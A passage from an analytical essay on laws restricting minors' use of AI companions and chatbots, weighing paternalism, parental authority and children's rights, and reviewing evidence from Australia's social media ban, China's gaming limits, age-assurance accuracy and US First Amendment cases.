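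The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and in June the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote. It had not become law by mid-November, when senators were trying to pass child safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that the Hawley measure in the defence bill was a different one that would let more victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms.

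California's September 2026 laws mainly bind companies. Besides the risk assessments and independent audits, developers must show what they did to reduce the risks, according to Levy. The laws go beyond company procedures by also limiting chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

In Italy, parents decide whether children under 14 may use AI, because Law 132 of 2025 requires their consent. From 14, minors can consent for themselves to the processing of their personal data, provided the company explains it in terms they can easily understand. The law covers AI in general, so the same age rule applies to homework assistants and AI companions.

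| Law | Main target | Effect on the 15-year-old | Who makes the main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Features | Keeps a chatbot without the twelve features | The legislature, and the attorney general for additions |
| GUARD Act (a bill) | Users under 18 | Loses AI companions | Congress |
| California | Companies | Depends largely on what each company changes | The company, subject to an audit |
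| Italy | Children under 14 | Can use AI without a parent's permission | A parent, until the child is 14 |

### Exploitation and harm to others

A government can defend some of these rules without claiming to know what is good for the user. It can argue, for example, that the company is exploiting people by taking unfair advantage of their weakness for its own gain. Hochul made this kind of argument when she signed the New York law, saying that "no company should be peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pretend to be their friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

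The argument is simplest when the company deceives or manipulates the user, and harder to make when the user knows exactly what the company is doing and still wants the product. Shiffrin's work on grossly unfair contracts offers a partial answer. A court that refuses to enforce such a contract may be declining to help one person take advantage of another, rather than protecting the weaker party from a bad choice. By the same reasoning, a court could refuse to make a lonely adolescent pay for a year's subscription to an AI companion. But a ban needs a further reason, because it does more than withhold the state's help.

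People can easily cite exploitation when their real worry is the effect of artificial friendship, which is a paternalistic reason for restriction. If a charity ran the same companion for free and had no interest in how long anyone talked to it, someone with that worry would still keep the 15-year-old away from it. New York's ban on prioritizing user engagement over safety guardrails mostly addresses exploitation, and a charity would have little motive to break it. The ban on implying a personal relationship would restrict the charity's companion as much as a company's.

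Adults can be exploited too. Minors may find exploitation harder to recognise, which is a reason to protect them more strictly, but a company that uses a 35-year-old's loneliness to sell a subscription does the same kind of wrong. New York's decision to drop every protection on its list for verified adults is therefore difficult to defend on this ground.

A government can also restrict a chatbot to protect other people, a reason Mill would have accepted. The amended GUARD Act would make it a crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it urges minors to commit violence. The original bill covered chatbots that encouraged violence by any user, which fits the aim of protecting others better because violence by adults hurts its victims just as badly.

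Harm to others is a weak argument for restricting ordinary use of AI companions. A friend may miss a 15-year-old who now stays in every evening to talk to one, but nobody has a right to the teenager's company.

### Would users rather that everyone stopped?

People sometimes use a product only because everyone else does. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was about $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so they appeared to value both platforms highly.

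The researchers then asked students about deactivating their accounts together with the other students at their university. The choices had real stakes because the researchers were prepared to carry some of them out. On average, students would have *paid* about $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. The average value students placed on leaving TikTok thus differed by $87 depending on whether the others left too. Fear of missing out explained an important part of the difference.

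If these answers are accurate, a rule that took everyone off TikTok would give many users something they wanted but could not get alone. It would not be paternalistic towards those users, because it would do what they preferred. It would still override the students who wanted to stay, and the average does not show how many did. Most participants were adults, so the result supports restricting adults as much as children.

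The argument does not apply as easily to AI companions. A companion works just as well if none of the user's classmates has one, and a 15-year-old who deletes it doesn't miss party invitations or group jokes. Most users who leave lose only the companion itself, and they lose it whether or not anyone else leaves.

AI companions could indirectly create a similar trap. Four friends might all prefer meeting in the park to talking to a companion, but prefer talking to a companion to waiting in the park alone. If three stay home, the fourth is better off staying home too. All four might welcome a rule that got them out of the house, but a user with nobody to meet would gain nothing from it. For this to happen on a large scale, companions would have to take up time that people would otherwise spend together, and many users would have to prefer spending it together. Researchers could find out by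 asking companion users Bursztyn's questions.

The problem is probably more serious for homework. In the Chinese study by Strömberg and colleagues, pupils' homework marks rose after they started using AI, but their exam results fell. A pupil who wants to learn without AI may therefore look worse than classmates who copy from it, and may feel forced to join them. Schools can deal with this without a state ban by giving less weight to homework and more to supervised work.

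### Parents' authority and its limits

Parents often know things about their children that no legislature could put in a statute, such as whether a 15-year-old is using an AI companion to rehearse a difficult conversation or to avoid going to school. They can also allow a companion for a month and then change their minds. Families disagree about what makes a good life, and a parent who thinks an artificial friend is harmless may be as loving and informed as one who finds the idea repellent.

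In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, complains mainly that Hawley's bill would not let parents consent to their child's use of a companion or register an account for the child. It adds that a blanket ban does not account for the differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, or between two 16-year-olds. ITIF would prefer companies to disclose what kinds of conversation their companions have with children and to give parents better controls.

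The bill's sponsors have mostly answered the objection that it is too broad. Hawley called it "very modest" and said companies could still offer minors age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure, according to Duball in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Blake Moore, who leads the bill in the House, said it would steer minors towards meeting people in person. Neither statement explains why a parent who disagrees should have no say.

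The implied answer seems to be that the state is acting for parents. Senator Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York law, said that legislators could no longer look parents in the eyes and say they weren't taking children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government. This is a good reason to help parents, but a poor reason to overrule those who have thought about the restrictions and disagree with them.

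A better argument for a rule that parents cannot waive is that some parents supervise their children less than others. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. Parents can't supervise a companion they don't know about. A consent form would at least tell them that it exists, but a tired or indifferent parent can sign without reading, and the children of such parents may most need protection.

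The tools parents have are also crude. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, the child asked about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better. The parents wanted the chatbot to find out what the child meant, correct misunderstandings and bring in a person when necessary, not just block the conversation. Most also wanted an alert when the child raised a sensitive subject. The controls companies offered at the time mainly determined whether, when and where a child could use AI. Parents who volunteer for such a study are probably more attentive than most, and even they could not have got what they wanted. ITIF's alternative would therefore require companies to build better controls first.

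The second consideration is pressure from other families. A parent who is alone in forbidding a product makes their child the exception, and may give in as a result. A legal rule removes this pressure, and a voluntary agreement can too. In the American "Wait Until 8th" campaign, parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed. An AI companion is useful to a child even if their peers don't have one, so the pressure to allow it is probably weaker, and such an agreement should be easier to keep.

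Children's interests can also differ from their parents'. An exhausted parent may welcome an AI companion that keeps a 9-year-old quiet every evening, regardless of its effect on the child. Another parent may deny a gay 15-year-old any private source of advice because they disapprove of what the adolescent might learn. A restriction that parents cannot waive would protect the first child but not the second. Protecting the second would require a legal limit on the parent's power to refuse access, which most proposals for parental control do not consider.

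The law treats parents and companies differently for alcohol. In England, a parent may give a 15-year-old a glass of wine at home, but a shop may not sell the child alcohol even with the parent's permission. The shop has a motive to sell more and does not know the family. A similar division for AI companions would have a serious flaw. Both the New York law and the GUARD Act put their duties on companies, so a parent could pass the age check and hand the phone to a 12-year-old without breaking either law. The company would then treat the child as an adult. A formal consent procedure would be safer for this child, because the company would know the user's age.

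It makes sense to let parents waive some protections but not others. No reasonable parent would want an AI companion to encourage self-harm, discourage a child from seeking help or plead with the child not to log off, so the child loses nothing if parents can't allow this. Parents can reasonably decide about memory, a friendly persona or an extra half-hour on Saturdays, because the value of these depends on the child, informed parents disagree about them, and mistakes are usually reversible. Ambrose proposes for chatbots in general a similar combination of safeguards against documented harms and meaningful parental controls for the rest.

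Even a parental consent requirement imposes on families, a criticism Mullin (2026) makes of another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. A parent who trusts a 16-year-old to manage alone may not want to approve and monitor each account, and parental authority includes deciding not to supervise.

### When children's rights conflict

Bagattini (2025), in *Leave them kids alone*, argues that the Convention on the Rights of the Child cannot settle whose claim takes priority when parents, the state and the child all have some claim to decide, because it lists rights without ranking them. For example, Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and Article 16 gives the child a right to privacy, but the Convention contains no rule for deciding between them. General Comment No. 25 does not supply one either and leaves the decision to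 national institutions.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells an AI companion about suicidal thoughts and begs it not to tell anyone. An alert to a parent would serve the adolescent's safety but compromise their privacy. If the adolescent is afraid of that parent, the alert might harm their safety too.

Bagattini is right that the Convention does not resolve such cases, but a fixed ranking of rights would probably make things worse. Always putting safety first would let a company show parents every message, while always putting privacy first would stop it from alerting anyone even when a child's life was in danger. The Convention lacks a good procedure for weighing the rights in a particular case. Bagattini mentions a UNICEF project in which committees that included psychologists and social workers did this for refugee children, though he regards the outcome as a practical compromise, not a solution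 in principle.

Bagattini also rejects two philosophical positions as incomplete. Brighouse holds that a child's view should be "consultative", meaning adults must listen to it but need not follow it. Bagattini replies that adults can then override a child's considered preference as if nothing had been lost. Grill avoids this problem by giving children's preferences the same kind of weight as adults', but Bagattini thinks Grill pays too little attention to companies that design products to exploit impulsive users. That criticism is too harsh, because Grill allows adults to interfere when a child's choice would do enough harm, and his view is compatible with government regulation of manipulative design.

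### Bagattini's proposal

Bagattini's own view comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's life at will, without having to answer for it. A slave with a kind master is unfree on this definition, even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any moment. But interference need not make a person unfree if it follows public rules, serves that person's interests and is open to challenge.

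For children, this means adults may restrict them if the restriction is not arbitrary, the child can contest it, and it loosens as the child grows up. Bagattini gives each party its own duties. Parents should discuss their decisions with the child and take the child's view seriously. States should restrain both parents and companies, and provide independent bodies such as a children's ombudsperson, an official who investigates complaints on children's behalf. Companies should let children help design their products. Bagattini adds that a feedback form would not be enough, because it places no real check on anyone's power.

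Bagattini, who wrote about social media rather than chatbots, suspects that automatic age limits are often a form of domination, but he accepts some firm restrictions. Societies already keep children out of casinos, and he thinks consistency may justify restricting digital products that carry similar risks of exploitation and lasting harm. Each of the four laws meets some of his conditions.

| Law | Is the power arbitrary? | Can a minor contest it? | Does it loosen with age? |
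|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Mostly not, but some terms are vague | Through the courts, though the complaints website is for companies' compliance | No |
| GUARD Act | Mostly not, since the rule is public and regulators' powers are limited | Through the courts only | No |
| California | Less than if companies acted unsupervised | Indirectly, by criticising published assessments | Depends largely on the company |
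| Italy | A parent can refuse without giving a reason | Not if the parent refuses | Yes, at 14 |

New York's legislature acted in public, and courts can review what it did. But Levy reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If nobody can tell, companies will draw the line themselves, and a 15-year-old won't know whether a feature is missing because of the law or the company's caution. The law requires the attorney general to run a complaints website, where a 15-year-old could report a chatbot that flattered them but could not argue that the chatbot should be allowed to remember their last conversation.

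The GUARD Act does better on arbitrariness in one respect, because it forbids the US attorney general to impose any requirement that the Act does not expressly authorise. It does worst on age, because it would bar 7-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike from AI companions, then lift the ban entirely at 18. ITIF doubts that the Act would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, so the courts would offer some way to contest it. However, companies and trade associations can afford such cases far more easily than adolescents can, and they would defend their own interests.

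California's approach leaves the company with much of the power, which is a danger under Pettit's theory. The audits and published assessments reduce the danger because they force the company to explain itself to outsiders. They would meet Bagattini's standard better if developers also had to ask minors about planned restrictions, publish the answers and explain why they rejected any of them.

The Italian law is the only one of the four that clearly gives authority to minors before adulthood. For children under 14, though, it may be the most arbitrary, because it requires parental consent. A legislature has to state its reasons and apply one rule to everyone, while a parent can refuse a 13-year-old a homework assistant out of anger about something else, and the law gives the child nobody to appeal to. Parental consent, which opponents of state bans usually see as the freer arrangement, does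 give parents more freedom, but whether it gives the child more depends on the parent.

Bagattini anticipates the objection that families are based on love and dependence and should not resemble courts. He answers that his conditions only limit parents' power and do not replace their care. If a parent refuses a child access to a homework assistant, it may be enough to explain the refusal and reconsider it later. An appeal to someone outside the family makes sense only when more is at stake, for example if a parent blocks a minor's only private way to get help with abuse.

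A fair procedure can produce a bad rule. A government might consult adolescents, publish its reasons and review a ban on AI companions every two years, and the ban might still leave most adolescents worse off. We can't call a restriction non-arbitrary without knowing whether it serves the child's interests, and that depends on the evidence about harm and benefit. Bagattini's conditions can therefore usefully add to an argument for a restriction, but they cannot replace it.

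If interference that people can contest does not dominate them, a legislature could ban AI companions for 35-year-olds as well as for children, as long as it did so openly and allowed appeals. Exempting adults therefore requires a further reason. Bagattini justifies treating children and adults differently by children's stage of development, and cites Franklin-Hall's argument about life authorship.

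But the emphasis on contesting power favours minors in one respect, because they have less power than adults to contest a restriction. In most countries, a 15-year-old who resents a restriction cannot vote against the people who imposed it, as an adult could, and by the time they can vote, a ban that ends at 18 no longer affects them. Legislators therefore have little to fear from the people they restrict, and each generation has less reason to fight the ban once it has outgrown it. A ban on minors should therefore expire on a set date unless legislators defend it again, with evidence from the minors who lived under it.

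## What bans cost and whether they work

Legislators who have to defend a ban every few years need evidence of its benefits and drawbacks. There is little such evidence for AI companions so far, because China's ban is only months old and New York's law has not yet taken effect. The best-measured comparison is Australia's social media law, which since 10 December 2025 has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. It sets no penalties for minors or their parents.

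### Who bears the costs

Minors who obey a ban lose whatever the product gave them, such as comfort or practice. Those who don't obey may switch to a service with fewer safeguards, which researchers call displacement. Adults have to prove their age. All minors, including prudent 15-year-olds, learn that the state does not trust people their age to make the decision.

Enforcement affects some of these drawbacks more than others. A ban that platforms ignore neither protects minors much nor deprives them of much, but some adults may still have to upload identity documents, and minors still get the message that they aren't trusted. Stricter enforcement protects minors more but also deprives them of more benefits. An evaluation of a weakly enforced ban is therefore a poor guide to the benefits or harms of a strictly enforced one.

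A ban's effect also depends on who obeys it. In the invented example used earlier to set an age limit, 65 of every 100 15-year-olds could use the more harmful product well, and each would lose 1 unit of benefit under a ban. The other 35 would each avoid 4 units of harm. If everyone obeyed, the ban would have a net benefit of 75 units. If instead 40 of the 65 obeyed but only 5 of the 35, the ban would prevent 20 units of harm and remove 40 units of benefit, so it would do more harm than good. This pattern is plausible because a 15-year-old who can stop using the product at midnight is probably also more likely to respect a rule. The reverse could happen if worried parents enforce the ban most strictly on adolescents who are already struggling.

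### Three months of the Australian ban

Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 803 minors aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
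| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (social media users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell much less. About 13% of the whole sample had an account before the ban and none afterwards. Most of these minors still used a restricted platform, which is possible on some sites without logging in, or through someone else's account. Only 3% of the sample went from having an account to not using any restricted platform in the previous four weeks. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change, which is to be expected when so few minors stopped using the platforms.

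Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 people aged 12 to 16 over a similar period. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the past week. To isolate the law's effect, the researchers compared participants just under 16 with those just over 16, assuming the two groups were otherwise similar. If the ban worked, daily use should have been clearly higher in the older group.

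The comparison of teenagers just under and just over 16 showed no clear difference, but it was too weak to detect one. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 for the analysis of daily use. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Australians can get a learner's driving licence at 16, which might also change their habits. If 16-year-olds used a platform less because their younger friends had left, the comparison would miss part of the ban's effect.

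The raw figures suggest the ban may have had some effect. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If use in the younger group would otherwise have risen by as much, the ban reduced it by about 18 points. But the older group included only 100 people, and daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed.

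A later study found no sign that the effect had grown by July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 adolescents aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. That comparison can't separate the ban's effect from the effects of other changes over more than two years, but it doesn't support the idea that the ban only needed a few more months.

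Other figures make the ban look more effective. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But one person can hold several accounts and open new ones, so this figure measures Meta's activity better than adolescents' behaviour. Industry data from two months into the ban showed one-fifth of Australian teens still using TikTok and Snapchat, according to Aaj News' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, Snapchat after social media ban* (2026). About a month later, the eSafety Commissioner's survey found that 34.6% of those aged 10 to 15 used TikTok and 27.9% used Snapchat.

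### Why so many kept their accounts

Most under-16s who kept an account did so without an elaborate workaround. Among the 357 in the eSafety Commissioner's survey who still had one, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. About 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. 12% had used a method such as make-up or someone else's identity document, 11% had help from a parent, and 7% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

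Barnes and colleagues similarly found that, among users of restricted platforms, 54% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 68% of 14- and 15-year-olds used their own accounts. The younger group more often borrowed someone else's account (29%, compared with 9%), and between 15% and 19% of each group had a fake one. The age check they reported most often was a request to state their age, which anyone can answer falsely.

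These results are better evidence of how the platforms behaved than of whether adolescents can get round a serious check. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube by March, and that in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. A law can also change what happens when a company does nothing. In Australia, users kept their accounts until a platform acted, whereas New York will withhold companion features until a user passes an age check. This would close off the most common way Australian minors kept access.

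### Displacement, secrecy and trust

Minors in the regulator's survey used messaging services and online games more often after the ban, and more of them used Reddit and Pinterest. Some of this increase may be displacement, but some may be seasonal, because the survey before the ban took place around the end of the Australian school year and the second one during term. Displacement does harm only when the new service is worse for the user than the old one, and moving to a group chat with school friends may be an improvement.

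There is no sign yet that the ban pushed minors towards chatbots. The eSafety Commissioner found no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of participants, depending on age group, said they now spent less time with AI companions, and 8% to 12% said they spent more. These answers include people over 16, whom the ban did not cover, so something other than the ban may explain the changes. Most of the younger participants had not left social media, so they had little social media use to replace.

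Secrecy may be a more immediate harm. The share of social media users whose parents did not know they used it rose by ten percentage points, but only among girls and among 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had worked. A child who is supposed to be off a platform has a reason not to tell a parent about a threatening message there. A 15-year-old who opens an AI companion account with a false date of birth could have the same reason to keep quiet, and the company would treat that user as an adult.

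The harm of being distrusted is harder to measure. Before the ban, 44% of the minors in the regulator's survey expected it to affect them badly, but afterwards only 20% said it had, and 65% reported no effect. AAP's *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* describes a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 12 to 24, in which supporters outnumbered opponents overall but more than half of those directly affected were opposed. People approve of rules more easily when the rules apply to someone else. Approval also doesn't rule out feeling insulted, since an adolescent can welcome relief from social pressure and still resent having had no say.

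### Less news

Many young Australians also get their news from social media. Notley, Chambers and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Ban*, surveyed 1,027 people aged 10 to 17 in February 2026. They divided the under-16s who had used restricted platforms before the ban into three groups by how much their use had fallen. In the group whose use had fallen most, about a quarter of the total, 51% said they now got less news, compared with 34% of those moderately affected.

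The share who said they got less news was also 22% among those whose own use had not fallen at all. The researchers suggest that these adolescents saw less news because their friends had left. Alternatively, some people may say they get less news whatever happens to their accounts. If so, the ban is a better explanation for the difference between 51% and 22% than for the whole 51%.

Notley and colleagues argue that the loss is greatest for those with the fewest alternatives. About 39% of the full sample used no formal news source, such as a newspaper, news website or television bulletin. Young people whose parents had not gone beyond secondary school used 1.5 formal sources on average, compared with 2.0 for those with a university-educated parent. This gap makes an unequal loss likely, although the figures measure each group's alternatives, not how much news each lost.

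Western Sydney University's *Young Australians are getting news from AI as often as news websites* reports that young people were less engaged with news in 2026 than in 2023. The researchers think the ban is probably one reason. If a broad chatbot law led companies to turn minors away from general-purpose assistants, some adolescents would lose a second source of news soon after losing the first.

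### Whether norms will change

Supporters of the Australian ban reply that it is much too early to judge. The government compares the ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many people drink under age, but few conclude that shops should sell alcohol to 13-year-olds, since a law can make a habit less common or delay it without ending it.

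The regulator's survey gives this reply some support. The share of minors who thought that people their age without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%. Beliefs about what others do changed more than behaviour did. Behaviour could follow, because social media is most useful when one's friends are on it. But the eSafety Commissioner warns that publicity about the law may explain the shift in beliefs, and that shift could fade if adolescents noticed that their classmates had never left.

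A ban may also do more for children who have not started using social media than for adolescents who would have to give it up. Barnes and colleagues think children now under 8 may benefit most, and that the full effects may take a decade to appear. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a government could use it to excuse ten years of disappointing results. The government should say in advance which earlier effects it expects, such as fewer 10-year-olds opening a first account.

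The regulator plans further surveys up to the end of 2027. An independent study could test the link with mental health more closely. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to assess children and adolescents aged 10 to 15 four times, once before the ban and then about 6, 12 and 18 months later. Participants report symptoms of anxiety and depression, do a memory task, and upload screenshots of their phones' screen-time records. For five days in each round, those with smartphones also answer short questions three times a day about their mood and what they have just experienced online or offline.

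The researchers can use these data to check whether participants who cut their social media use felt better afterwards, and whether this varies with age. That is more useful than comparing averages for a population in which most people kept their accounts. Some participants will also turn 16 during the study and regain legal access.

The study has several weaknesses. It had only one round of questionnaires before the ban, so it can't show whether the participants' mental health was already getting better or worse. Adolescents' moods also change with age, and the participants will be a year and a half older by the last round. The families volunteered for 18 months of questionnaires, and 83% of the parents had been to university. The team calculated that it needed 321 adolescents. It began with 375 adolescent-parent pairs but expected 30% to drop out, which would leave about 260.

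Even a perfectly enforced ban might change average mental health only slightly. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Evaluations should therefore report results for heavy users and struggling adolescents separately.

### China's limits on gaming

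China has tried for longer, and with stricter rules, to limit minors' online gaming. In 2019, it restricted under-18s to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021, it cut this to one hour a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts. They counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days a week. After China's 2019 playtime rules, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided beforehand that anything less than a doubling was too small to matter, so they concluded that heavy play had not meaningfully changed. A check on the 2021 rules gave a similar result.

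The main weakness is that the data did not include players' ages. Most accounts may have belonged to adults, whom the rules did not restrict, so a large fall in play among minors might not show in the total. The data also came only from games built with one company's software. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But a 14-year-old playing on a grandparent's account would count as an adult, so the real fall may have been smaller. The two results are compatible if large companies enforced the rules and smaller ones did not, or if minors moved to adults' accounts.

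### From social media to chatbots

The value of an AI companion, unlike that of social media, doesn't depend on whether a minor's friends have one. Minors may therefore feel less pressure to evade a ban on companions, but a change in norms would also do less to reduce companion use.

AI companions are also much easier to replace than social networks. A new social network is of little use until a user's friends join it, but a user who loses one companion can ask another chatbot to play the same character within minutes. Anyone with a suitable computer can also download an AI model and run it with no company checking their age. Users banned from companions could therefore move quickly, possibly to services without any crisis safeguards. But a companion usually needs an account to remember its user, so removing the account might take away more than it does on YouTube, where people can watch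 without logging in.

Character.AI provided a natural test of a ban when it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day, lowered the limit over the following weeks, and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. Its chief executive said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, although this figure relied largely on self-reported ages.

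Character.AI's withdrawal of the feature for minors would be good evidence if researchers had followed the same adolescents before and after it. They could have asked how many gave up companions, how many claimed to be adults, and how many moved to ChatGPT or a smaller app. Site traffic alone would not answer these questions, because a user who left might be meeting friends or talking to a less careful chatbot. Character.AI also removed the feature for all minors at once, so no similar group kept it for comparison.

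In February 2023, the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, analysed users' reactions and found that many mourned as if they had lost a partner. Forum posts come disproportionately from the most upset users, and the study did not concern minors. But the reaction suggests that a ban could do the most harm in its first weeks, when users in distress lose something they turn to. Character.AI's gradual reduction was kinder than the overnight freeze on accounts that the GUARD Act would require. A government could also let existing users export their conversations and tell them whom they can contact for support.

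### How companies check age

Any law that treats 15-year-olds and 35-year-olds differently requires age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. Companies can verify age through an official document, a bank or a mobile phone company, estimate it from a photograph of the user's face, or infer it from behaviour. OpenAI, for example, considers how long an account has existed and what times of day the person uses it.

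Facial estimation is quick and doesn't require a document, but it is imprecise. Software estimates a person's age by comparing their image with many faces of known age. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, the best average error on a set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. The errors were usually larger for women than for men.

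An average error of a few years in estimating age matters little for a 35-year-old but a lot for someone near the age limit. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an age-estimation program's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, or an average error of about 2.4 years. A company that must keep out under-18s can admit everyone the program estimates to be at least 18, or add a safety margin and admit only those it estimates to be at least 21.

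| Real age | Share who pass if the program must estimate 18 or over | Share who pass if it must estimate 21 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5% | under 1% |
| 15 | 16% | 2% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% |
| 19 | 63% | 25% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% |
| 35 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The safety margin keeps out most 17-year-olds but also fails three-quarters of 19-year-olds, who then have to prove their age another way. No threshold avoids both errors, and a higher one keeps out more minors but makes more young adults produce a document. Real errors also don't follow a smooth curve, and a determined 15-year-old can try several times or ask an older friend to pose.

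We can't calculate a true error rate for age checks from the Australian evidence. In the survey, 18% of account holders said an age check had misjudged them, but that figure leaves out people whom a check had correctly caught, and many of the other account holders had never faced a check. One Australian parent reported that facial estimation had judged both a 13-year-old and a 15-year-old to be over 16.

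Document checks are more accurate for people who have documents, but not everyone does, and a minor can borrow one. If a company infers age from behaviour, most users are never asked to prove their age, but the company analyses how everyone uses the product. If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can correct this by submitting a selfie or an identity document.

### The cost to adults

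The 35-year-old may gain nothing from an age check but has to hand over private information to pass it. The danger is greatest with AI companions because the company may already hold the user's most intimate conversations, and a leak would be far more damaging if these were linked to a passport. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Discord had used such documents to handle appeals about age.

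A better system can keep users' identities separate from their chatbot use. The user proves their age once to an independent checker, which issues a digital token showing only that the holder is over 18. The user presents this token to the chatbot company, which learns that they are an adult but not their name. In the strictest designs, the checker doesn't learn where the token is used. This prevents most of the loss of privacy if everyone follows the rules. It doesn't help adults who cannot pass the first check, and a token that doesn't identify its owner is easier to lend to a younger sibling.

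Some adults will give up instead. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an addiction or a violent spouse may not believe that the age check is anonymous, even if it is. Counts of successful checks will not include this harm. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began, and that VPN subscriptions rose, in some cases by more than 1,000%. The fall probably includes minors whom the checks kept out, as the law intended, but also adults who refused the checks and users of any age whose VPNs made them appear to be abroad.

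### What American courts allow

In the United States, bans also raise a constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects minors' speech and access to information as well as adults'. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". Because the law restricted protected speech based on its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling need and is narrowly drawn to meet it.

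California failed on both counts. Its studies showed correlations between violent games and aggression but did not prove causation. The effects they found were small and similar to those of other media. The law did not restrict violent cartoons, which cast doubt on its purpose, and it restricted even minors whose parents did not object to the games. The Court doubted that the state was helping parents by enforcing what the state thought they ought to want.

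In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Under earlier decisions, minors have no constitutional right to sexual material that is obscene for them, although adults may have a right to see it. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state with the power to keep such material from minors may also use the ordinary means of doing so, including asking for proof of age. He considered the burden on adults incidental, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which meant serving an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

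Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a law requiring adults to identify themselves before reading protected material directly restricts their speech. She thought that giving one's identity to a pornographic website, which might record or share it, was a real deterrent. She argued that Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well, but she did not say that Texas would necessarily have lost.

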